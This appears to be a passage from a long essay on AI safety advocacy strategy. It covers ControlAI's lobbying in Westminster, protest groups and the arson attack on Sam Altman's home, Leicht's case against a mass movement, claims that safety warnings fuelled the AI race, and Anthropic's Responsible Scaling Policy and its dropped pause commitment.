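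Friends of the Earth went further than either with its Big Ask campaign of 2005. Around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, 412 MPs signed a motion, and within three and a half years Parliament had passed the Climate Change Act. ControlAI has also tried letters from constituents, but more than 10,000 emails brought in only an estimated five to ten supporters. Its signatures came overwhelmingly from private meetings. They are good evidence that the expert strategy was too timid about naming the danger, but little evidence about whether mass politics would work.

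### What a signature commits a legislator to

Signing the statement formally commits a legislator to very little. It notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority, and asserts that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. It also calls on the British government to deliver on its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. A politician can agree to all this without personally expecting extinction or promising to vote for anything. Signing is public, however, because ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* displays supporters' names and faces.

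Supporters also want different things. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads the campaign in Parliament, said that success would mean serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities, along with guardrails and formal recognition of the threat. The former defence secretary Des Browne (2026) went further and argued for prohibiting superintelligence, because no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control.

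A commenter on *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community* doubted that briefings and signatures proved anything, and said it would be more convincing if many of the politicians involved made AI takeover a core issue. The essay on political will partly supports this doubt, citing research on deep canvassing in which a ten-minute doorstep conversation shifts attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. It concludes that a single meeting with an official does almost nothing. If so, many of ControlAI's signatories may have agreed to a modest request without changing their priorities.

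Many parliamentarians were evidently willing to support later proposals that went well beyond the original statement. In March 2026, 11 MPs sponsored an amendment that would have let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, which ControlAI had drafted, to ban the development of superintelligence in Britain. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* explains that the bill would create criminal offences, restrict the precursors of superintelligence and oblige the government to seek a global ban. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support.

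The government refused to back the bill, and private members' bills very rarely become law without government support. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in the autumn that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the data centres and energy and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model there. He therefore saw no need to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer who thought he was overstating the law. A company that trains a model on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit from the owners, but is unlikely to be committing a crime.

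Narayan had clearly heard of superintelligence, and ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office, so ignorance explains backbenchers' silence much better than ministers' inaction. Ministers hear mostly from people other than ControlAI. lgonza found at least 530 documented meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

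### The protest groups

If ministers know about the danger and still do not act, campaigners need some way to make inaction politically damaging. PauseAI, the best-known AI protest group, wants governments to halt development of the most advanced systems. It welcomes anyone who supports its proposals, whatever their reason for worrying about AI, and bars members from illegal activity.

In 2025 a handful of other activists went on hunger strike in the Bay Area, Britain and India, targeting AI companies rather than governments. Michaël Trazzi, who fasted outside Google DeepMind's London offices for a week, told Transformer for its article *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that a one-day protest could not put pressure on a company.

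AI safety protests are still small. Trazzi's Stop the AI Race march in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, has said that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, concluded in a 2025 report that most AI advocacy was slow, led by experts and cut off from the wider public. It thought social movements were well suited to a technology that changes quickly and affects so many parts of life. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the report, argues from climate campaigning that very different groups can help each other if they agree on an overall goal. Striking screenwriters, neighbours of data centres and people who fear extinction have not yet agreed on one for AI. Climate campaigning may offer a model for organising a movement,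 but it isn't evidence that enough people want to join one about AI.

Some people who want a mass movement think the AI safety community is too socially narrow to build one. Transformer described the marchers in San Francisco as mostly men and nearly all white, but according to a 2025 poll by the Seismic Foundation, women are more than twice as concerned about AI as men. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, argues that organisers should start with the people AI affects most, because they will fight hardest. They may be looking for work in a market that AI has disrupted, or have found their faces in sexual deepfakes, and few of them work in AI safety.

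The message may be too narrow as well. In Seismic's polling, existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites Seismic's finding that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, even though campaigners were talking about it more. It concludes that extinction is a good argument to put to parliamentarians but a bad way to open a conversation with the public. The decline may not have lasted, because Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 has since brought superintelligence to much wider attention.

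### Leicht's case against a movement

In September 2025, two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, Leicht, a prominent commentator on AI policy, urged the community not to build a popular movement. *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* first argues that such movements hold together around a few fixed demands, and that supporters often treat a change of demand as a betrayal, while useful AI policy has to change with the technology. If people had mobilised around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around a fixed threshold of training computation, they would now be campaigning for something unworkable. Transparency rules and whistleblower protections are more practical, but Leicht doubts that they can inspire a mass movement.

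Progress would also be hard to see. Road-safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits and still tell whether they are succeeding, because they can count deaths, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Some apparent victories might be harmful, such as when a company stops releasing its most advanced models but keeps using them internally.

Leicht expects other grievances to fill this gap. Most people who want AI regulated are worried about jobs, inequality, the environment or the power of technology companies, and a movement would have to recruit them. Politicians could then satisfy the movement with popular laws that do nothing about catastrophic risk.

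Finally, he thinks paying to organise the public would discredit support that already exists. His example is the Senate's 99–1 vote in July 2025 against a moratorium on state AI laws. Populists such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn had voiced public opposition, and senators believed it was genuine. If AI safety funders had spent the previous year building a movement on the populist right, supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed that opposition as manufactured. Politicians care about a few thousand activists mainly as a sign of what many more voters think, and activists recruited through a paid campaign are a poor sign of that.

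His first point has held up worst. He wrote that AI safety had no goal as ambitious as leaving the European Union, but within weeks the Future of Life Institute was calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, and a year later Sobel's bill put one into legal language. A ban on superintelligence doesn't need rewriting whenever companies change how they train their models. But Narayan's response shows the danger of a simple, loosely defined demand, which a minister could claim to have met already.

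Nobody has answered the point about progress. According to the essay on political will, about 40 members of Congress have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, a number that has been doubling roughly every five and a half months, but only about three have proposed legislation. These figures measure politicians' attention, which may or may not improve safety.

Leicht's worry about manufactured support has some basis. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a gathering in Berkeley where video creators who usually covered romance novels, climate change and tech tips learned how to warn audiences about rogue AI. The investor Marc Andreessen has already dismissed communication about AI risk as propaganda funded by "unaccountable dark money". But the moratorium vote also supports the other side's main claim, that senators respond to public anger. Leicht wants that anger to stay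 spontaneous, which leaves campaigners with no way to produce it when they next need it.

The movement-builders reply that the community can't keep AI out of popular politics by staying away. McCoy says Congress will legislate one way or another, and that the groups that have organised will shape the result. If the public already ranks extinction last among its concerns, allying with people who have other grievances can hardly push it lower, and may be the only way to get it into a bill. Rogers thinks technical people underestimate how much the public can understand.

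Some activists also point to SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. It would have required little more than safety plans, audits and protection for whistleblowers, but leading AI companies fought it hard. These activists conclude that moderation won the community no goodwill, so it has little to lose by asking for more. Although the bill shows that a modest request can fail, a bigger one might not have done better.

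### The radical flank and the attack on Altman's home

Leicht also worried that protests could discredit experts. Protests get more press coverage than policy papers, so the public might judge every AI safety organisation by the movement's worst behaviour. This would be a negative radical flank effect, in which a movement's militants reduce support for its moderates. Leicht accepted that much research finds militants increase support for moderates, provided people can clearly tell the two apart. He doubted that people could do so in AI safety, where the same donors might be funding both.

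Social Change Lab's favourite positive example is Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads in 2021 to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the tactic and the group said it had failed, but Social Change Lab credits it with making insulation a much more prominent issue, after which moderate groups won policy changes. Energy prices were also rising steeply at the time, so the protests were not the only cause. Rogers says violence is different because it can tarnish a whole movement.

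The AI safety community soon had a case of its own. In the early hours of 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters and reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack listing the names and addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about existential risk and reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum over the previous couple of years. PauseAI condemned the attack at once, but Transformer and others reported his connection to PauseAI, much as Leicht had feared.

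There is less evidence of lasting political damage, at least in Britain. Five months after the attack, more than 70 parliamentarians were asking for a ban on superintelligence. ControlAI had briefed many of the campaign's supporters in person, so they had good reason to distinguish the campaign from the petrol bomb attack, as Leicht's own condition requires. American politicians may have reacted differently, since the attack happened there and officials were already suspicious of the community's donors.

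Moderate organisations can also create that distance deliberately. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on AI extinction risk, parted with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, about two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He later said he regretted his words and had meant that people would reasonably want the work shut down.

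Activists and their critics explain the attack in opposite ways. Transformer suggests that political organising gives frightened people a better option than violence, and notes that decades of climate activism have not led to the violence against oil executives that one might expect. But the suspect had already found PauseAI, which has rules against lawbreaking, and had apparently spent a long time in its forum. One case can't settle whether organised protest restrains people like him, but this one doesn't support the idea that it does.

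### The nuclear freeze

Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI's British branch, is encouraged by the campaign against the slave trade, whose few founders lobbied Parliament while building popular support. That campaign took 20 years to win its first major law. The nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s is a closer precedent because it dealt with a technical danger and a race between two powers. It also grew much faster.

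In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, drafted an appeal for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. She had the knowledge to be an expert adviser, but she took her proposal to peace groups. Churches and town meetings soon adopted it. On 12 June 1982 perhaps a million people rallied for disarmament in New York. That autumn voters approved a freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums, and in May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149.

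The freeze campaign had the advantages Leicht thinks AI safety lacks. It kept one simple demand for years, and governments could check compliance by counting missiles. It also survived the accusation he fears most. President Reagan claimed in late 1982 that foreign agents had helped instigate the movement, but the House still passed the freeze resolution six months later.

The United States and the Soviet Union never adopted the nuclear freeze. The Senate rejected it, and in 1984 Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it. Many Americans must have favored a freeze but voted for Reagan because other issues mattered more to them. Polls show large majorities for regulating AI, but those people may also vote on other issues.

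Even so, Reagan's public tone towards Moscow softened in early 1984, and in December 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated an entire class of missiles. Historians disagree about how much the campaign contributed. Reagan himself disliked nuclear weapons, and little would have happened without Gorbachev. The campaign probably made it harder for an American president to refuse publicly to negotiate, while officials and arms-control specialists worked out the terms. The treaty came seven years after Forsberg's appeal, which is longer than many in the AI safety community think they have.

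## The arguments that the strategy expired or backfired

People who doubt mass movements can still think the AI safety community chose the wrong strategy. Leicht argued in February 2025 that the expert strategy had stopped working, and that September he opposed building a movement. Other critics go further and say the community started the race it feared by telling rich and powerful people how much AI could do.

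### Why 2023 was hard to repeat

Leicht published his diagnosis a week after the Paris summit dropped "safety" from its name. He thought the strategy had once worked well, because safety advocates were often the first to explain AI to politicians. His main example is Rishi Sunak, whose repeated meetings with them as Britain's prime minister led to the British AI safety institute and the Bletchley summit. In 2023, good explanations were scarce and politicians knew they needed them, so whoever supplied one could add a warning and a policy proposal.

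Leicht argued that by 2025 politicians knew more about AI, and thought they knew even more than they did. Advisers now had to argue for one policy over another, as any lobbyist does, and needed allies and political capital to have any influence. In Haas's terms, politicians felt less uncertain and so gave experts less of an opening, even if they still understood little about AI.

The advisers' reputation had changed too. In 2023 they could talk to a conservative about national security and to a liberal about reining in big technology companies. Two years later AI safety had a reputation as Biden-era regulation, and an aide could find out with one search which side an expert had taken on SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. Leicht thought politicians would distrust anything they remembered the other party asking for the year before, however cleverly an adviser reframed it.

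Leicht offers no survey of politicians, and ControlAI's results in Westminster count against the first half of his argument. Its staff were still introducing legislators to superintelligence in 2025 and 2026, and many signed after a meeting. But Leicht was writing about decision-makers in the countries that lead in AI, and most of ControlAI's supporters are backbenchers and peers. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, fits Leicht's description much better, because he knew the subject and had already made up his mind.

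### Three missing sources of leverage

Once politicians have views of their own, someone has to give them a reason to prioritize safety. Leicht considered whether voters, a political party or quiet bipartisan deals could provide one, and thought the community couldn't count on any of them.

Americans tell pollsters they favour safety rules, but few rank AI safety, or any broader issue it might belong to, among the issues that matter most. Opponents can tie their case to issues people do vote on, such as economic growth, cutting bureaucracy and staying ahead of China. Leicht traces this weakness to effective altruism's early decision to be an elite movement. He thinks it will be hard to correct because that decision shaped the movement's organisations, leaders and even arguments.

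A party that adopts a cause usually gets some of it into law when it next wins a majority. AI safety had attracted the opposition that a Democratic cause attracts, but little support from Democrats. Few of them objected when Vice President JD Vance rejected the word "safety" in Paris, and few tried to protect the American AI safety institute. No prominent Democratic campaign had promoted the party's achievements in regulating AI.

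That left what American commentators call "Secret Congress", the bills that pass with votes from both parties because hardly anyone is watching. This works only for policies with small downsides. When the downsides are large, one side can gain by publicizing the policy and calling it partisan. Many safety measures seem to have large downsides, since they might slow growth or help China, and for Republicans in 2025, supporting them also meant voting for something they associated with Joe Biden. This is a serious problem for the defenders' hope that officials can act quietly while few voters care.

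An accident might change all this, as the Three Mile Island accident did for nuclear power. Leicht did not want to rely on that, because AI "could go well up until it goes really badly".

### Renaming and small wins

Leicht did not offer a new strategy in February 2025, but he warned against two tempting responses. One was to rename AI safety "AI security" while keeping the same proposals. He wrote that if the head of AI security asks Congress to restrict the open release of models, people will notice the resemblance to last year's head of AI safety. He argued that a new name helps only if it signals a new agenda, and asked which of their 2023 recommendations advocates would give up. Advocates had already added secure data centres and tough export controls to their proposals, but this had not rid them of their reputation.

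A reply to Leicht, *AI Safety Policy Won’t Go On Like This*, defends reframing by arguing that outsiders hear the movement only as a plea not to be killed, and that this is about the least attractive pitch in politics. Another reader thought the security argument really was different, because it treats AI as a danger to the state itself and so appeals to governments that care little about harm to others. Neither response names a policy that advocates should drop.

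The test-ban debate suggests what experts might lose by dropping an agenda. A third reader pointed Leicht to a history of the scientists who opposed nuclear testing on moral grounds. They found that they had to uphold the nuclear deterrent to have any influence, and equally qualified scientists then disputed their technical case anyway. The test-ban advocates had changed their agenda in substance, as Leicht recommends, and still lost much of their standing as neutral experts.

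He also warned against victories that would hurt the movement's credibility more than they helped its cause. He had in mind strict enforcement of the agreements that survived from 2023, support for state AI bills, and alliances with industries that feared AI or with environmentalists who opposed data centres. If an obscure clause in a large state bill drove three start-ups out of business, opponents would blame the safety movement and bring it up in every later fight. He thought the movement would gain little in return, since it was "very unlikely that Texas legislation will meaningfully shape the nature of the singularity". He suggested that advocates might even distance themselves from such bills.

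This advice assumes that credibility should be saved for a more important fight, but people who expect transformative AI within a few years can't be sure there will be a later one. State laws also proved more useful than Leicht expected. In his 2026 essay *The Flood*, he supported a draft federal bill that would have copied the most ambitious of them in exchange for preemption. His doubts about alliances have held up better, since he blames the draft's hostile reception partly on safety groups' commitments to partners who would never accept that trade.

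"Expired" may be too strong, because officials became more interested in expert testing again in 2026, after seeing what models could do to computer networks. A strategy that depends on officials feeling uncertain will lose influence when they feel confident and regain some of it after a shock. Leicht's point about allegiances is harder to answer, because a new shock won't make people forget which side an adviser was on.

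### How safety ideas helped to found the labs

Critics were accusing the AI safety community of causing what it feared before ChatGPT was released, but *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. To warn people about superintelligence, advocates have to convince them that it could be built and would be immensely powerful. A listener with money or an army may accept both claims and conclude that he should have it first. Landau-Taylor argues that software entrepreneurs drew this conclusion in the 2010s and that governments will draw it next.

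Landau-Taylor has been around the wider rationalist community for some time. He recalls raising the objection in 2013 with two of its leaders, one of them the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which grew out of Eliezer Yudkowsky's work. Both agreed that their campaign might well speed up AI, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh that risk.

There is good evidence that safety ideas helped start DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, was a donor to Yudkowsky's institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of its events. Jaan Tallinn also invested early. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* credits Yudkowsky with helping to introduce Thiel to DeepMind's founder, and quotes Sam Altman as calling Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Elon Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future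 of Life Institute conference, and months later they helped found OpenAI. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. The group that left OpenAI in 2021 to found Anthropic cited safety as its reason, and Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX soon invested $500 million in the new company.

Fear of what others might do with AI made Musk and OpenAI's executives keener to control it themselves. *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial pitting Musk* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Musk's testimony in his lawsuit against OpenAI. He said under oath that he had long had "extreme concerns" about AI and had wanted OpenAI to be a "counterpoint" to Google, which then had most of the money and talent. The judge noted that he had since started another AI company, xAI. According to Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026), OpenAI's executives were already worrying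 in 2017 that Musk "could become a dictator".

The community also contributed technical work. henryaj points out in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* that Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, both early effective altruists, helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to turn a raw language model into a helpful assistant. They meant it as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell. A small group of effective altruists also worked out early how predictably models improve with size, which gave investors more confidence to put hundreds of millions of dollars into a training run. At OpenAI, Amodei pushed to use all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer for one language model, despite the doubts of colleagues who wanted to scale up more gradually.

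Still, the founders had other motives and influences. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, credits Thiel's complaints about technological stagnation with turning Altman towards ambitious engineering, including AI. Yudkowsky originally wanted to speed up the arrival of superintelligence, so some of what he passed on may have been excitement, which the founders might have picked up from any gifted enthusiast, with or without the warnings.

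### Whether the warnings caused the race

A race needs several competitors who are afraid of losing, and the records of their fears mostly concern business. In June 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, emailed Satya Nadella, its chief executive, and Bill Gates about OpenAI. Scott was "very, very worried" that Microsoft was falling far behind its competitors (Confino, 2024). In the email, which a court later made public (Nadella and Scott, 2019, *Thoughts on OpenAI*), he wrote at length about how ambitious OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain were, and how that ambition was shaping data centres and chips. Nadella replied that the email explained why he wanted "to do this". Microsoft invested in OpenAI that year.

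Altman was already thinking about competitors before ChatGPT came out. Willison (2026) reproduces an email of 1 October 2022 in which Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a small model that people could run on their own computers, before Stability AI or someone else did. He wanted to do this partly because he thought it would make it harder for new rivals to raise money.

Microsoft was trying to catch up with Google, and OpenAI was trying to keep newcomers out. Landau-Taylor concedes that he and his friends had imagined safety researchers racing foreign projects, as in the space race, but got "profit-driven competition between different American companies". However, the community had helped start two of the three labs in Scott's email. Without them, Microsoft would have had less to fear in 2019 and no obvious lab to invest in.

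The effect of the warnings depends heavily on their timing. Even if nobody had warned of catastrophe after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, investors would still have seen a product that millions of people took up within weeks, and Google would still have seen a threat to its main business. Leicht, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* (2025), observes that the most promising route to advanced AI ran through products people would pay for, and that venture capitalists were happy to fund it. These investors can hardly have learned much about AI's power from the extinction statement of May 2023 that they could not have learned by using AI themselves.

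The warnings of the preceding decade are harder to dismiss, when few people were listening to anyone about superintelligence. DeepMind had enough money when it started in 2010, but later ran so short that it sold itself to Google in 2014. According to a review of *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby's history of DeepMind, Thiel had stopped investing by late 2012 because the company had become too expensive and, strangely, too mainstream for him. DeepMind might not have survived without its first believers. henryaj doubts that anyone else was about to spend millions on training language models, but admits that it might all have happened anyway.

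Google's researchers were working at large scale by 2019, so someone would probably have built a capable chatbot before long. The community plausibly made this happen months or a few years sooner, and strongly influenced which companies got there first. Losing even one year would be a serious loss to people who think safety research needs as much time as possible. They can reply that AI would otherwise have come from companies that cared less about the danger. By 2021 the community's money mattered less, because researchers leaving a famous lab could raise funds from ordinary investors, but its approval may still have helped Anthropic recruit.

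Very little of this involved the bet on expert advice and international cooperation. The people who inspired DeepMind and OpenAI were talking to founders and investors, not advising governments or negotiating between them. Critics can say the habit was the same, since in both cases the community tried to change the world by convincing a few powerful people. But a government that hears the same warning has options an entrepreneur lacks, including regulation, and how governments responded is a separate question.

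### What governments did with the warning

Landau-Taylor predicted that the American government, once convinced, would "drive research and development for military purposes". Scholars call part of this process securitisation, which Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, define as talking about AI as a security issue in a way that justifies exceptional political treatment. They analyse 25 American statements to find out what drove it, but a study of statements can't establish what officials would have done if nobody had talked about AI this way.

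Leicht suggested that when prominent people predict that the security services will take control of AI, others rewrite their proposals to fit, funding follows, and the prediction starts to come true. AI companies might welcome this because a close relationship with the government keeps out new competitors. Safety advocates also had a reason to welcome it, because Republicans who would never regulate a commercial product might agree to make a strategic one safer. Dan Hendrycks, a leading safety advocate, co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which proposed that great powers threaten sabotage to deter one another from building destabilising systems. Leicht feared that if the security services took control, secrecy would shut out voters and outside experts, because the government could always say that critics did not know what its systems could do.

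But he also found that little of this had happened by March 2025, nearly two years after the extinction statement. The Pentagon's AI contracts were a tiny part of its budget. When President Trump presented Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of private investment in computing for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian benefits and risks. China's government seemed to treat AI companies much like carmakers, controlling them far less than it controlled military contractors.

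The security state has since become more involved in AI, as Anthropic found when it refused two military and surveillance uses. In *Locked Down*, Leicht now expects national-security control of AI because states are powerful and the risks are "very real". If he is right about the reason, governments would have reacted to the models' capabilities anyway, and warnings could only have changed when they did so. The federal government has also not taken over research in the way Landau-Taylor expected. The leading developers were preparing to go public in 2026, and *The Flood* describes federal policy as alternating between licensing by decree and leaving the companies alone.

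Landau-Taylor also objected to buying time at all. He thought American institutions were getting worse, so a delay might deliver superintelligence to a less competent government. But many safety researchers want the time for technical work, which accumulates whether or not governments improve. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* added that dangerous AI would probably cause smaller harms first, and that slower progress would give people more time to learn from them. Landau-Taylor's argument also depended on his view that there was no good reason to expect superintelligence soon, which looks much weaker after the progress of 2025 and 2026.

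### Ngo on influence and backlash

A group can provoke resistance even if it doesn't cause anyone to join a race. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo (2024) argued that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that increase its power, whatever its members' motives. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, prefers to hire people who share its concerns, and tries to keep research and models from being released publicly. Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, thought that every effective group does some of this, but that the safety community did more than most because it acted with urgency, focused on results and was drawn to elites.

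Outsiders can't inspect motives, and they know that people who want power usually have a persuasive argument for why they should get it. Sensible outsiders therefore defend themselves by ignoring the argument and looking at who would gain more control. Ngo saw this defence in attacks on billionaire philanthropy, conspiratorial journalism, the question of "whose values" AI would serve, and the rise of a movement for open-source AI and faster progress. He expected power struggles over AI to get harder as people who are very good at winning them realised how valuable control over AI was.

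Landau-Taylor's essay is a good example of the reaction. It describes Open Philanthropy's $10.5 million grant to the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the government, and notes that RAND's president was a longtime effective altruist who was briefly an Anthropic trustee. Landau-Taylor sees young ideologues on a steady path to power, where a member of the community might see a sensible way to get expertise into government. According to *Have we already lost?*, some members of the Trump administration went further and treated AI safety as a plot by Anthropic to capture its regulators. The same account estimates that Anthropic now employs most of the field's talent, weighted by skill. Other readers called the estimate an exaggeration, but the accusation is easier to believe the closer the estimate is to the truth.

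AI companies and their investors had money to lose from regulation, so they would have fought even a poor and humble safety movement if it had come close to passing a law, and they would probably have accused it of something. This is a problem for Ngo's argument, which better explains why the accusation persuaded people with no stake in the industry. His argument also fits Leicht's account of a 2026 Democratic primary in New York, where one network of super PACs (committees that may spend without limit on elections) backed a candidate who championed AI safety and an industry network spent heavily to stop him. The fight made him famous, but he lost. Leicht concluded that opponents can cancel out concentrated spending with a fraction of the money, and that candidates elsewhere had learned to avoid the subject.

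Ngo recommended seeking legitimacy, for instance by informing the public or designing checks on concentrated power, and caring more about whether decision-makers are competent than about whether they already worry about AI. He also wanted people to stop thinking it was their job to "ensure" that everything goes well, because anyone with that job will try to control everyone else. Landau-Taylor, who disagrees with him about much else, also recommends more capable institutions.

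A reviewer later gave Ngo's essay a score of zero. The reviewer did not dispute its facts, but thought American politics would polarise around any issue voters cared about, however modestly the safety community behaved, unless the country changed its electoral system. If so, informing the public would bring some of the conflict Ngo hoped to avoid. It might still be worth doing, since a community that has made its case openly is harder to portray as a conspiracy.

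## The case for working through the companies

Landau-Taylor criticizes the AI safety community for helping to found the leading labs. Many people who work in those labs see the same history as an opportunity. A handful of companies decide how to train advanced AI, how carefully to test it and when to release it, and employees can influence those decisions without first persuading ministers or voters. On this view, safety-minded people should join the companies, show that careful development is profitable, and write rules that rivals, and later lawmakers, will copy.

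### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "Race to the Top" and gives the fullest account of it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the chance of disaster depends on developers' choices rather than being fixed, so one careful company can make the whole industry safer. Other companies can adopt the safety methods it publishes, and they will imitate its practices if these attract good staff.

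Amodei gives an example from recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible because AI companies compete fiercely for researchers, but Amodei is the only source, and the story favors his company. This pressure should also work best for practices that require little sacrifice. A company may well publish a safety report to avoid losing recruits, but it is much less likely to give up a year's lead.

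Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback. A leading company can put more pressure on the others to raise their standards, but being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

Researchers have a separate reason to work inside a large lab. In the discussion of *Have we already lost?*, one commenter said that most of the interesting or worrying behaviours don't appear in small models, so people without access to the largest ones are studying the problem on "hard-mode". The big labs also publish late or not at all, so they may already know what an outsider discovers.

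The theory has had some success with rules. Anthropic (2026), in a review of its own record, notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first Responsible Scaling Policy. California, New York and the European Union have since started to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic believes the voluntary policies helped shape these laws. If so, a rule spread from one company to its rivals and then to lawmakers. But the requirement that spread furthest was to publish a plan, which a company can do without slowing down.

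### How a frontier safety policy works

The original policies were conditional promises. A company names a capability that would make a model dangerous, tests its new models for it, and specifies the safeguards required for a model that has it. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company stops training more powerful models or holds back the new one.

Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, after the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle pathogens. Level 3 deals mainly with models that could help people of modest means make chemical or biological weapons. It requires classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. In 2023 the company left the higher levels largely undefined because nobody had yet built the systems they were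 meant for.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), currently at version 3.4, shows how the scheme works for the danger that worries the company most, AI that does AI research.

The threshold is a system that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers. Anthropic counts a model as having crossed it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is a plausible cause.

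Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their algorithms, which together amount to a ninefold increase in scale. Two such years amount to an 81-fold increase, which a company would have to achieve in a single year to meet the test. The normal rate must also be the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, so one unusually good year won't trigger the safeguards.

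Past that threshold, the policy recommends that any developer make a strong case that no user could do catastrophic harm with the model or with stolen weights, even with a powerful state's backing, and that no insider could either, including the company's chief executive. It also recommends a strong case that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own.

Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard by itself. It plans to keep and analyse complete logs of its critical AI development, test its models' behaviour systematically, pursue ambitious research on security and publish the results.

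Anthropic still promises to pause, but only in particular circumstances. If it has such a model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make the strong case. The promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations.

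### What happened to the pause

The first version of Anthropic's scaling policy, from September 2023, promised more, committing the company to pause scaling its models or delay deploying them whenever it could not comply with the safety procedures for the level they had reached. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, called this perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) opened by calling itself "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

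Anthropic did carry out part of this policy. In May 2025 it switched on its Level 3 safeguards. It has also applied safeguards when it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. The company says the policy made staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model and led them to build better classifiers.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the general commitment to pause. It first explained that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer show that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are already available. It had hoped that other companies and governments would act together once a model crossed a threshold, but nobody is persuaded to act when it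 is unclear whether a model has crossed one.

Stronger safeguards also looked unachievable for a single company. The RAND Corporation has described a level of security that could stop the best-equipped states from stealing a model, and judged it "currently not possible" without help from the national security community. The American government, meanwhile, had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic argues that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier.

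GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* confirms that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, but stresses that the company lowered no safeguard already in place. Anthropic had moved some future safeguards, such as a demanding RAND security level, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company gave the press a shorter explanation, citing "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

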